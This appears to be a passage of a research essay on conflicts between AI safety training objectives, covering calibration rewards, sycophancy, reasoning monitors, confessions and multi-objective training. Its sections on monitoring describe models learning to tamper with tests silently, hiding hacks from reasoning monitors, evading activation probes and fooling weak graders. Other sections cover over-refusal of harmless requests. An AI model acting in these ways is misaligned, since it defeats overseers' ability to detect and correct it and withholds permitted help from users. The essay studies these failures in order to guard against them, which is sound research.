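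The loss may be partly superficial. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models state in words with confidence calculated from their internal probabilities and then recalibrated. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated confidence. The comparison is uneven because only the second measure was corrected, but it shows that the models still have usable information about how likely they are to be right.

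Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust*, studied other properties besides calibration. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset for teaching helpfulness and harmlessness. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers through one of two common algorithms. The table gives changes relative to the starting level.

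| What the test measured | Average change | Stage that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that an act is morally wrong | Improved by 31% | Imitation, then smaller gains from the pairs |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Imitation |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* | Fell by 25% | Imitation |
| Revealing personal details that the user had asked the model to keep private | Rose by 12% | Pairs |
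| Toxic language | No clear change | – |

The higher morality scores may reflect a greater readiness to say "yes" rather than better moral judgement gained at the expense of truthfulness and fairness. The morality test asked whether an act was wrong, and in all 983 cases it was, so the right answer was always "yes". The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that simply became more inclined to say "yes" would do better on the first test and worse on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that a tendency to agree with users explains the rise in stereotyping, and they think training for helpfulness made the models readier to reveal private details. A greater readiness to agree and comply could therefore explain three of the five results: those for morality, stereotyping and privacy.

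Training the model to imitate the preferred answers caused most of the loss of truthfulness and the increase in stereotyping, so these results are better evidence about the data than about learning from preferences. Preference training on other data can have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

Some of the damage no longer appears in leading models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini almost always refused to disclose personal details in tests by Deniz and colleagues, so the leakage that Li and colleagues found looks largely fixed. The loss of truthfulness can be avoided. It is harder to tell whether preference training still worsens stereotyping, because the large comparisons of recent models test finished products, not the same model before and after preference training. Stated confidence was still poorly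 calibrated in 2026, with errors of 0.16 to 0.27.

### Warmth and agreement

Developers also train models to be pleasant to talk to. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested how this affects the rest of a model's behaviour. A language model was instructed to rewrite existing answers so that they sounded caring and informal, validated the user's feelings and offered reassurance, while leaving every factual detail unchanged. Models trained on the rewritten answers nevertheless made more errors and became more sycophantic.

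The rewriting was meant to preserve the facts, so the training shouldn't have taught the models new falsehoods. The persona account is a plausible explanation. In human writing, people who comfort others often avoid contradicting them, so a model trained to sound like such a person may also learn that habit.

If so, a model playing an agreeable character should be more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 characters to play and thousands of opinions to agree or disagree with. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

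However, playing a character usually made the models less sycophantic than they were by default. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time without a character and 5% on average with one. The prompts also asked about opinions, so agreeing wasn't necessarily untruthful. An agreeable manner does seem to encourage agreement, but the default assistant can be more sycophantic than many of the characters.

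Evidence from larger models suggests that developers and users can separate pleasantness from falsehood fairly easily. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement. A judge model rated sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. The average rose from 1.90 for the second generation to 2.64 for version 2.5, then fell for the third. An instruction to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises cut the average across all versions from 2.21 to 1.16. On demands for praise, where the models did worst, it cut the score from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer instruction that prescribed several steps of reasoning worked less well in seven of the eight versions.

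If one instruction removes most of the sycophancy, the models must have known enough to disagree. But Keough didn't test whether it also made them contradict users who were right. That is a real risk, since Buchan's steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement with true statements.

Keough also found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. The untruthfulness scale counts agreement with the user's errors, so it overlaps with sycophancy by definition. The judge was itself a Gemini model, and Keough and three relatives were among the five people who checked its ratings. The large effect of the instruction is more convincing than the exact correlation.

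### Rewarding calibration directly

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². At p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27. If the model can find an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it can raise its expected reward to 0.36. The reward therefore encourages the model both to look for the best answer and to report its confidence accurately.

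Not every calibration reward has this property. A common alternative to the Brier score bases its penalty on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At p = 0.3, a candid answer scores 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores higher, at 0.

Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task that included an always-wrong answer. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave that answer with zero confidence, leaving it with perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it kept making real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of deliberate failure "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it can also occur on practical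 datasets.

Improving calibration therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the reward is well designed. But the proof only covers what the reward favours, and real training may fall short of that. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method that also uses the Brier score, is still meant only to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

The Brier reward is closely related to the proposal to score abstention. In one version of that proposal, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" earns t. Suppose the trainer draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Its average score is then

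qc + (1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 + R/2,

because R simplifies to 2qc − q². Rewarding a model for abstaining at the right moments, over all possible stakes, thus gives it the same incentive as rewarding its stated confidence.

Pleasing people is harder to combine with calibration and truthfulness. Suppose that raters like confidence for its own sake, and that this adds b × q to the reward. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p + b/2. With b = 0.2, a model with a 30% chance of being right would state 40%. No choice of weights removes this bias as long as raters reward confidence itself. The bias disappears if they reward clarity or kindness but not confidence. The Brier reward also requires questions whose answers the trainer can check, which many conversations don't provide.

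### How often current models guess

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists a few tests that now take abstention into account, including AA-Omniscience from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. AA-Omniscience defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. GPT-5's rate by this formula was about 86% in the experiment with 4,326 questions, and the remedy lowered it to about 24%.

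The best models of autumn 2026 differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Models of broadly similar ability can evidently behave very differently when they don't know something.

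A developer can also change the habit without making the model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that the improvement had not reduced accuracy. The 59% in November suggests that such progress can partly reverse.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because a model that never answered would score 0%. It also doesn't measure the share of all answers that are false. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and answers 59% of the rest falsely, it gives about 6 false answers. If another answers 30 correctly and 4% of the rest falsely, it gives about 3, but leaves 67 questions unanswered. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a false answer does.

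## Whether training a model to behave well makes it harder to inspect

A reward for calibration works only if the trainer can check the answer. For harder tasks, developers also look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning or its activations. They may be tempted to penalise those signs during training, but the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving without showing the signs.

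### Why a penalty on reasoning can backfire

Suppose a model is learning to write programs and earns 1 point for each program that passes its tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while tampering with the tests works 90% of the time. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and subtracts points if the reasoning mentions tampering. The table gives the expected score.

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.8 |
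|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and mentions it in its reasoning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tampers without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the larger penalty, open tampering scores lower than honest work, but silent tampering still scores highest. Training won't necessarily produce silent tampering, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Silent tampering may also fail more often if the model needs to write out a plan to tamper reliably, and honest work scores higher if silent tampering succeeds less than 40% of the time.

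Models differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models. More control should make it easier for a model to hide a plan.

Google has seen what this kind of penalty can do, because it once applied one by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. These are the changes over the course of training, as Cheng quotes them:

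| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Hacking seems to have become more common during training, with silent hacks accounting for the increase. If there were 100 hacks at first, the first row suggests there were 126 later. The silent ones would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the open ones fell only from 89 to 80. The larger silent share doesn't by itself show that the model hid more, because the share would have risen by about as much if training had eliminated 69 of the 89 open hacks and left the silent ones alone. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was hacking more.

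In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar result in 2025. When they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

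Written reasoning is incomplete even without such a penalty, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. At the start of Google's run, the model left about one in nine of its hacks out of its written reasoning.

### Pressure that nobody aimed at the reasoning

Other parts of training can also make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats the reward-hacking experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues with open models. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common addition to reinforcement learning that discourages the model from drifting from what its original version would have written. In these runs, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described its work as solving the problem.

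One plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the KL penalty is larger for a candid plan to cheat than for ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a cheat. Runs without the penalty led to more emergent misalignment. The penalty may therefore have limited the spread of bad behaviour while making the remaining hacks harder to detect, an unintended conflict between two safety properties.

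A penalty on the final answer could affect the reasoning in a similar way, because the same weights produce both. Google's comparison run suggests this effect can be small. When OpenAI rewarded a model for a range of good traits, a second model could still detect misbehaviour from the first model's reasoning, so a model can behave better without its reasoning becoming less informative.

Penalising internal signals carries the same risk. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate of a layer's activations, and a deceptive plan produces the activations (3, 4). Training against the probe might remove the plan, but it might instead change the activations to (0, 5), which are just as strong and which later layers can learn to use. The probe then reads zero although the plan is still there. Researchers could train a new probe to find it, but they would need examples in which they know the model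 is deceiving them.

Training that targets only a model's outputs may leave its internals informative. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. It cites a study of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. The methods mostly suppressed the knowledge when the model was in use and left its internal traces almost unchanged. This is a weakness in the unlearning methods, but it suggests that a model's internals can be used to check its behaviour, as long as nobody trains the model against that check.

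### Rewarding a model for confessing

Developers can also reward disclosure directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

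To see why the separation matters, suppose a model has cheated and a single reward covers everything. Admitting the cheating earns the model h points for honesty but loses it c points, because the grader now knows about the cheating. The model scores higher by admitting it only if h is greater than c. A developer who raises c to discourage cheating therefore also discourages admissions.

With separate rewards, training adjusts the answer y to raise a score A(y) and the confession z to raise another score, H(y, z). A doesn't depend on z, so confessing to cheating doesn't lower A, however heavily A penalizes the cheating itself. H doesn't count towards the reward for the answer, so the model gains nothing by cheating in order to have something to confess.

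This argument requires the judge to score true confessions above false ones. OpenAI often had no independent record of whether the model had complied, so the judge had to rely on the evidence in the confession. The researchers think honest confessions score higher because a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. That may not hold for a model much more capable than its judge.

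In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the first has 11 words and the second has 19. The labels could have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this figure is a share of all cases, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A model that confessed in every case, even when it had followed instructions, would score 0%, so false confessions matter too. According to OpenAI, most errors of either kind came from confusion rather than an attempt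 to mislead.

In a second experiment, more relevant to the conflict, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the answers looked better to the weak judge but became less accurate according to a stronger one, so the model was learning to fool its grader. The confessions became more accurate despite the weak judge, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. Hacking became more common, as it had in Google's run, but this time it became more visible instead of less, which is what we would expect if it matters where the reward is applied.

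Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI tested them only on a small scale. They also can't reveal faults that the model fails to detect. But they still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning, so they may remain useful if that reasoning becomes uninformative. I expect the benefit would shrink if developers started using confessions to decide which answers to penalise, because confessing a fault would then lead to a penalty again.

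### Explanations that reveal training data

Inspection can conflict with privacy even if nobody trains against it. In 2021, Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed that explanations based on gradients can help an attacker with membership inference. A simple classifier shows why. If it computes the probability p of a "yes" by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w, the gradient of p is

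p(1 − p)w.

At p = 0.8 the factor in front of w is 0.16, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. The size of the gradient therefore reveals how confident the classifier is, even if the developer publishes only the label and the explanation. Since networks tend to be more confident about their training records, a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training data. Explanations that include influential training examples reveal those records directly.

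DP-SGD limits the first kind of leak because its guarantee covers anything computed from the trained model alone. The guarantee doesn't cover explanations that also use the training data. A developer can therefore keep explanations that use only the model private, but has to accept the side effects of private training on accuracy and calibration.

### Fairness and the quality of explanations

Explanations can also help people check whether a model treats groups fairly, so ideally fairer models would have better explanations. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to improve explanations. Their classifiers identified medical occupations from short biographies and used the facts of court cases to predict which human right a state had violated. In the table, the gap is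 the difference in performance between biographies of men and women, or between cases against Eastern European states and others. Overlap is how much of a reference explanation the classifier's explanation recovered. People marked the reference explanations for the biographies, and an automatic procedure produced those for the court cases.

| Training | Biographies, gap | Biographies, overlap | Court cases, gap | Court cases, overlap |
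|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 52.0% | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| Fairness method that penalises large raw scores | 1.0 | 49.4% | 2.9 | 49.9% |
| Fairness method that penalises easily predicted successes | 1.9 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 49.2% |
| Classifier that must decide from a selected extract | 1.7 | 45.7% | 0.6 | 57.1% |

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explanation quality are independent, and Gupta and colleagues report that improving one doesn't reliably improve the other. But the fairness methods often failed to make the classifiers fairer, so the experiment is better evidence about those methods than about how explanations would change if a classifier did become fairer.

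In a later study, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier on the same collection of court cases with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The penalty pushes apart the internal representations of words with opposite meanings that relate to warmth or competence. It left the gaps between groups about the same. To test the explanations, they kept the 5% of the text that an explanation ranked highest, masked the rest, and measured how far the prediction moved. The average shift rose from 0.128 to 0.170, which suggests that the explanations became less faithful.

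When they paired the same words at random, the shift rose by almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162. The harm therefore came from pushing word representations apart, not from fairness, which supports the view that side effects come from the method used rather than the property it is meant to produce. The measure is questionable, though, because keeping 10% of the text instead of 1% barely changed the result for the ordinary classifier. The score may depend more on how a classifier reacts to heavily masked text than on the quality of the explanation.

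Training can improve explanations if it targets them. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) studied hate speech classifiers whose explanations matched human judgement better for posts about some groups than others. Making the predictions fairer did not remove this inequality, but adding a reward for picking out the words that people had marked helped reduce it. However, agreement with people doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, because a classifier could learn to highlight the expected words while deciding on other grounds. Similarly, a language model can write innocent-looking reasoning and then cheat.

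### Testing whether placement matters

Google's run and OpenAI's confessions differ in too many other ways to show that their opposite results come from where the pressure was applied. In a better test, researchers would train copies of one model on tasks where cheating is possible and they can detect every cheat independently, for example with hidden tests. They would apply pressure in a different place for each copy.

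| Where the pressure falls | If placement causes the conflict | If any pressure to behave well causes it |
|---|---|---|
| On cheating itself, which hidden tests detect | Silent cheats don't become more common | Silent cheats become more common |
| On mentions of cheating in the reasoning | Silent cheats become more common | Silent cheats become more common |
| On an internal probe for cheating | That probe fails, but the reasoning stays candid | The probe fails and the reasoning becomes less candid |
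| On cheating itself, with a separate reward for confessions | Confessions stay accurate | Confessions become less accurate as cheating falls |

The researchers should count silent cheats per task instead of reporting only their share of all cheats, since that share also rises when open cheating disappears. They should run each version with and without a KL penalty, and hide the reasoning from the grader in some runs to measure spillover from the answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework to measure how strongly different training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers could use it to estimate how much of any increase in silent cheating came from the penalty on reasoning and how much from the rest of the training.

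## How to train one model on several safety objectives

Developers usually want one model to be safe in several respects, so they have to decide how to combine the training objectives as well as where to apply them. Each objective alone would change the model's weights in some direction, and the main methods differ in how they handle conflicts between those directions.

### Four ways to combine objectives

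In the table, θ is the model's weights, L₁ and L₂ are the losses for two objectives, and g₁ and g₂ are the directions of change in θ that would reduce each loss fastest.

| Method | Formula | Case it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ | The developer can say how much of one property is worth giving up for another |
| Constraint | Minimise L₁ while keeping L₂ ≤ b | One property has a minimum that the model must meet |
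| Gradient projection | If g₁·g₂ < 0, replace g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂, and treat g₂ likewise | The objectives pull against each other at some training steps |
| Merging | θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) | Developers have already trained separate models from the same starting point θ₀ |

The mix of training data can act as the weights in a weighted sum. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) warns about data in which some examples reward only helpfulness and others only safety. A stock refusal does well on the safety examples, so the model learns to give one. Judging every answer on both properties should remove that shortcut.

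Weights can also fail when one objective is much easier than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever the weights. They propose giving the easier reward only when the answer passes a threshold on the harder objective. A developer could, for example, reward a friendly tone only in correct answers. In their experiments, this improved the higher-priority objective more than a larger weight did, though they tested objectives such as correctness and brevity, not safety.

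To minimise one loss, L₁, while keeping another, L₂, below a limit b, the trainer minimises L₁ + λ(L₂ − b). It raises λ while L₂ is above b and lowers it, but never below zero, while L₂ is below b. A constraint is therefore a weighted sum whose weight is adjusted during training. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses this approach to maximise helpfulness while holding average harm below a limit. Two learned models score the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harm. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as achieving a balanced trade-off between the two. But a limit on average harm allows a model to be very harmful on rare requests if it is harmless on the rest.

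Merging lets a developer change the balance between properties without retraining, but averaging two models' weights does not average their behaviour. For example, a tiny network that computes a × b × x returns x both when a = 2 and b = 0.5 and when a = 0.5 and b = 2. Averaging those weights gives a = b = 1.25, and the merged network returns about 1.56x. Starting both models from the same weights θ₀ makes such mismatches less likely. A private model also loses its privacy guarantee when it is merged with an ordinary model trained on the same records. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares merging with the more usual approach of mixing the training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

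### What conflicting gradients show

Gradient projection comes from the 2020 method PCGrad. Suppose two objectives have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6, so a small step along either gradient alone harms the other objective. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), which has a dot product of 0.4 with each gradient, so a small step in that direction improves both objectives.

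Now make the first gradient three times as long, (3, 0), perhaps because the trainer measures that loss in different units. The sum becomes (2.4, 0.8), and the second objective gets worse. Projection repairs this as follows:

1. Remove from (3, 0) the part that opposes g₂. This leaves (3, 0) + 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 1.44).
2. Remove from g₂ the part that opposes (3, 0). This leaves (0, 0.8).
3. Add the results to get (1.92, 2.24), which improves both objectives.

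The next table gives the effect of each possible step, measured along the two original directions.

| Step | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal lengths | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Plain sum, first gradient three times as long | +2.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, with both gradients projected | +1.92 | +0.64 |
| The same, with only the longer one projected | +1.32 | +1.00 |
| The same, with only the shorter one projected | +3.00 | −1.16 |

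With two objectives, projecting both gradients always preserves a fraction 1 − c² of the improvement each objective would get from its own gradient, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. Here that is 64%. The guarantee doesn't hold for three or more objectives, because removing the conflict with one gradient can bring back a conflict with another.

A negative cosine therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a frontier, where no small step improves both objectives. If both gradients are non-zero, some small step improves both unless the cosine is exactly −1.

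The conflict may also come from the data. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of a user's task and a safety objective. The cosine was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples, so the two hardly interacted, but the conflict grew with the share of harmful examples. The method projects only the user's gradient, which protects safety even when that gradient is larger than the safety gradient. This is similar to protecting refusal features in Llama-3-8B, except that the protected direction changes at every step.

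*NeuronGuard* (2026) instead picks one of the two gradients at random and projects only that one, so neither objective has lasting priority. If the trainer then adds the two gradients, the second objective gains 1.00 half of the time and loses 1.16 the other half (last two rows of the table), so on average it gets slightly worse. Random choice treats the objectives equally only if their gradients have similar lengths.

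### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

In the example, a developer could also improve both objectives without projection, by multiplying the longer gradient by any weight between 0.2 and 0.55 before adding the two gradients. Many researchers suspect that elaborate methods do little more than this kind of reweighting. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard techniques to prevent overfitting and keep training stable, matched or beat more complex methods. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) cites another comparison in which avoiding competition between gradients made performance worse.

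In theory, a weighted sum cannot find every point on a frontier, as *AutoScale* (2025) notes. Suppose the only achievable models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two properties. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme models has a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced model's average is 4, so the sum never selects the balanced model. Requiring a score of at least 3 on each property does select it. *AutoScale* adds, however, that weighted sums have done about as well as other methods in large experiments, and that the harder problem is finding good weights without much computation.

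Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of tasks. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods for training language models by reinforcement learning to be accurate, brief and clear. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the methods made answers briefer and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, seven of the nine improved all three properties, and only the fixed weighted sum sacrificed one. Accuracy fell in all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

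They explain the losses with a simple law. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high total score s more likely, so for a small step of size η, the average reward for one objective changes by about

η × Cov(rₘ, s),

where rₘ is the reward for that objective and the covariance is over the model's current answers. Suppose that rewards for truthfulness and brevity each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5. With equal weights, truthfulness has a covariance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the total, so it rises. If brevity counts three times as much, the covariance is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and truthfulness falls. The sign can also change during training as the model's answers change, so weights that work at the start may do harm later.

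Lu and Jiang's method raises an objective's weight whenever this covariance falls too low. Its final accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for fixed weights, but this was still 10 points below the method's peak. The method is still a weighted sum, so the result supports adjusting the weights during training more than abandoning them. None of the three objectives was a safety property, so safety training may behave differently.

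A weighted sum of losses is a sensible first choice for properties that a loss can measure, but a privacy term in that sum, however large its weight, cannot replace the clipping and noise of DP-SGD.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Developers often want to combine existing defences without redesigning them. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a rule called Def\Con that predicts whether two defences will work together:

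1. If both apply at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it can undo the first.
2. If they apply at different stages, they are compatible unless the earlier one relies on a weakness in the model.
3. If the earlier one does rely on a weakness, they conflict if the later one removes it.

For example, an owner can teach a network to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a secret pattern, then use the pattern to identify stolen copies. This relies on the network being easy to manipulate. Adversarial training makes manipulation harder, so the two methods conflict, as the rule predicts.

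The rule correctly predicted the result for seven of eight pairs of defences that others had already tested, and for 27 of 30 pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested on small image classifiers. Because most pairs are compatible, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rule's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. This was 90% for the first eight pairs and 81% for the other 30. The second figure rose to 86% when better settings removed a conflict that the rule had failed to predict. A simpler rule, that defences conflict only if they apply at the same stage, scored 40% and 36%.

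All three errors on the new pairs were conflicts that the rule missed. In one, the developer trains a network adversarially and then prunes it, removing some of its weights to disable hidden triggers. On photographs of faces, this cut accuracy under attack from 37% to zero. Pairs that the rule predicts are compatible therefore still need to be tested.

The study also left out the ten pairs in which both defences apply during training. These include adversarial training with DP-SGD, and fairness training with either one, the combinations that matter most for a model meant to be robust, private and fair. The rule predicts that all ten pairs conflict if developers use the methods unmodified. A joint objective can work better, as it did in the adversarial training that gave more weight to categories on which the model performed poorly.

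### Combining methods that need no training

Developers can also try to make a finished language model safer with prompts, steering or changes to how it picks words. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations on Llama-2-7B, each using one method of each kind. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The table shows three of the combinations.

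| Combination | Refuses harmful requests | Accuracy on *TruthfulQA* | Accuracy on a bias test | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 40% |
| Safety prompt, steering towards truth, comparison of predictions from different layers | 100% | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Analysis of the user's intention, steering towards truth, avoidance of words that a badly behaved version would favour | 100% | 41.4% | 35.8% | 81% |
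| Safety prompt, steering against bias, avoidance of the same words | 85.0% | 35.9% | 47.1% | 42% |

The last combination made the model more truthful and less biased, but it weakened refusals and cut the quality of the model's general answers from 7.0 to 1.9 out of 10. Si and colleagues call the first combination the best overall, although it doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless requests.

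These results are weak evidence about current models. Llama-2-7B already refused almost every harmful request, so it had little room to improve on safety. It also scored 24% on a general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, so the question format, which the bias test also used, may not have suited it. In tests of single methods, a safety prompt had milder side effects on a larger model. It raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 23% in Mistral-7B but only from 0% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on the bias test fell by 10 points in Mistral-7B and 2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt improved safety and truthfulness in both models.

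### Ten kinds of failure at once

Chen and colleagues ran the most extensive test of joint training, in which AI agents also worked on ten kinds of failure at once. For a week, the agents proposed ways to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters. After each attempt, a judge model scored the result on each kind of failure, including deception, sycophancy, concealing uncertainty and help with harmful acts. Of 340 attempts, 116 improved all ten scores. In a second run, on a model with 72 billion parameters, 141 of 227 attempts did.

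The safety objectives conflicted mainly with helpfulness. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests or caused certain other side effects. Refusals were a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in the first run and 84 of the 90 in the second. The table compares the best accepted attempt in the first run with the highest-scoring rejected one. It shows what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each attempt closed.

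| Dimension | Best accepted attempt | Highest-scoring rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful acts | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

A developer who had left refusals of harmless requests out of the evaluation would have picked the rejected model and seen a large improvement on nine of the ten dimensions. However, a better method might reach the higher scores without the extra refusals, so the accepted model is not necessarily the best possible.

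Only two of the 340 attempts made any of the ten dimensions significantly worse. Help with harmful acts worsened most often, in 135 attempts. This is good evidence that many kinds of good conduct can improve together if developers train for all of them. It doesn't show that they usually do, because the agents were searching for methods that improved everything. As in OpenAI's study of good traits, the tests covered only conduct that a judge can see, not properties such as vulnerability to membership inference or error rates across groups.

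Chen and colleagues also had an AI agent try to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. They rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse. With about 2,400 training examples, the best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Joint training on a small dataset can therefore work on a large, capable model, at least by the measures the agent was optimising.

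### The order of training

Later training can undo earlier training, as when fine-tuning on ordinary tasks weakened refusals. One precaution is to keep the model close to the original. Chen and colleagues found that 63% of the methods agents proposed for single failures either penalized drift from the original model or mixed some ordinary instruction data with the new examples. OpenAI replaced 5% of its usual data with conversations about good traits, which avoided a separate stage that might have overwritten earlier training.

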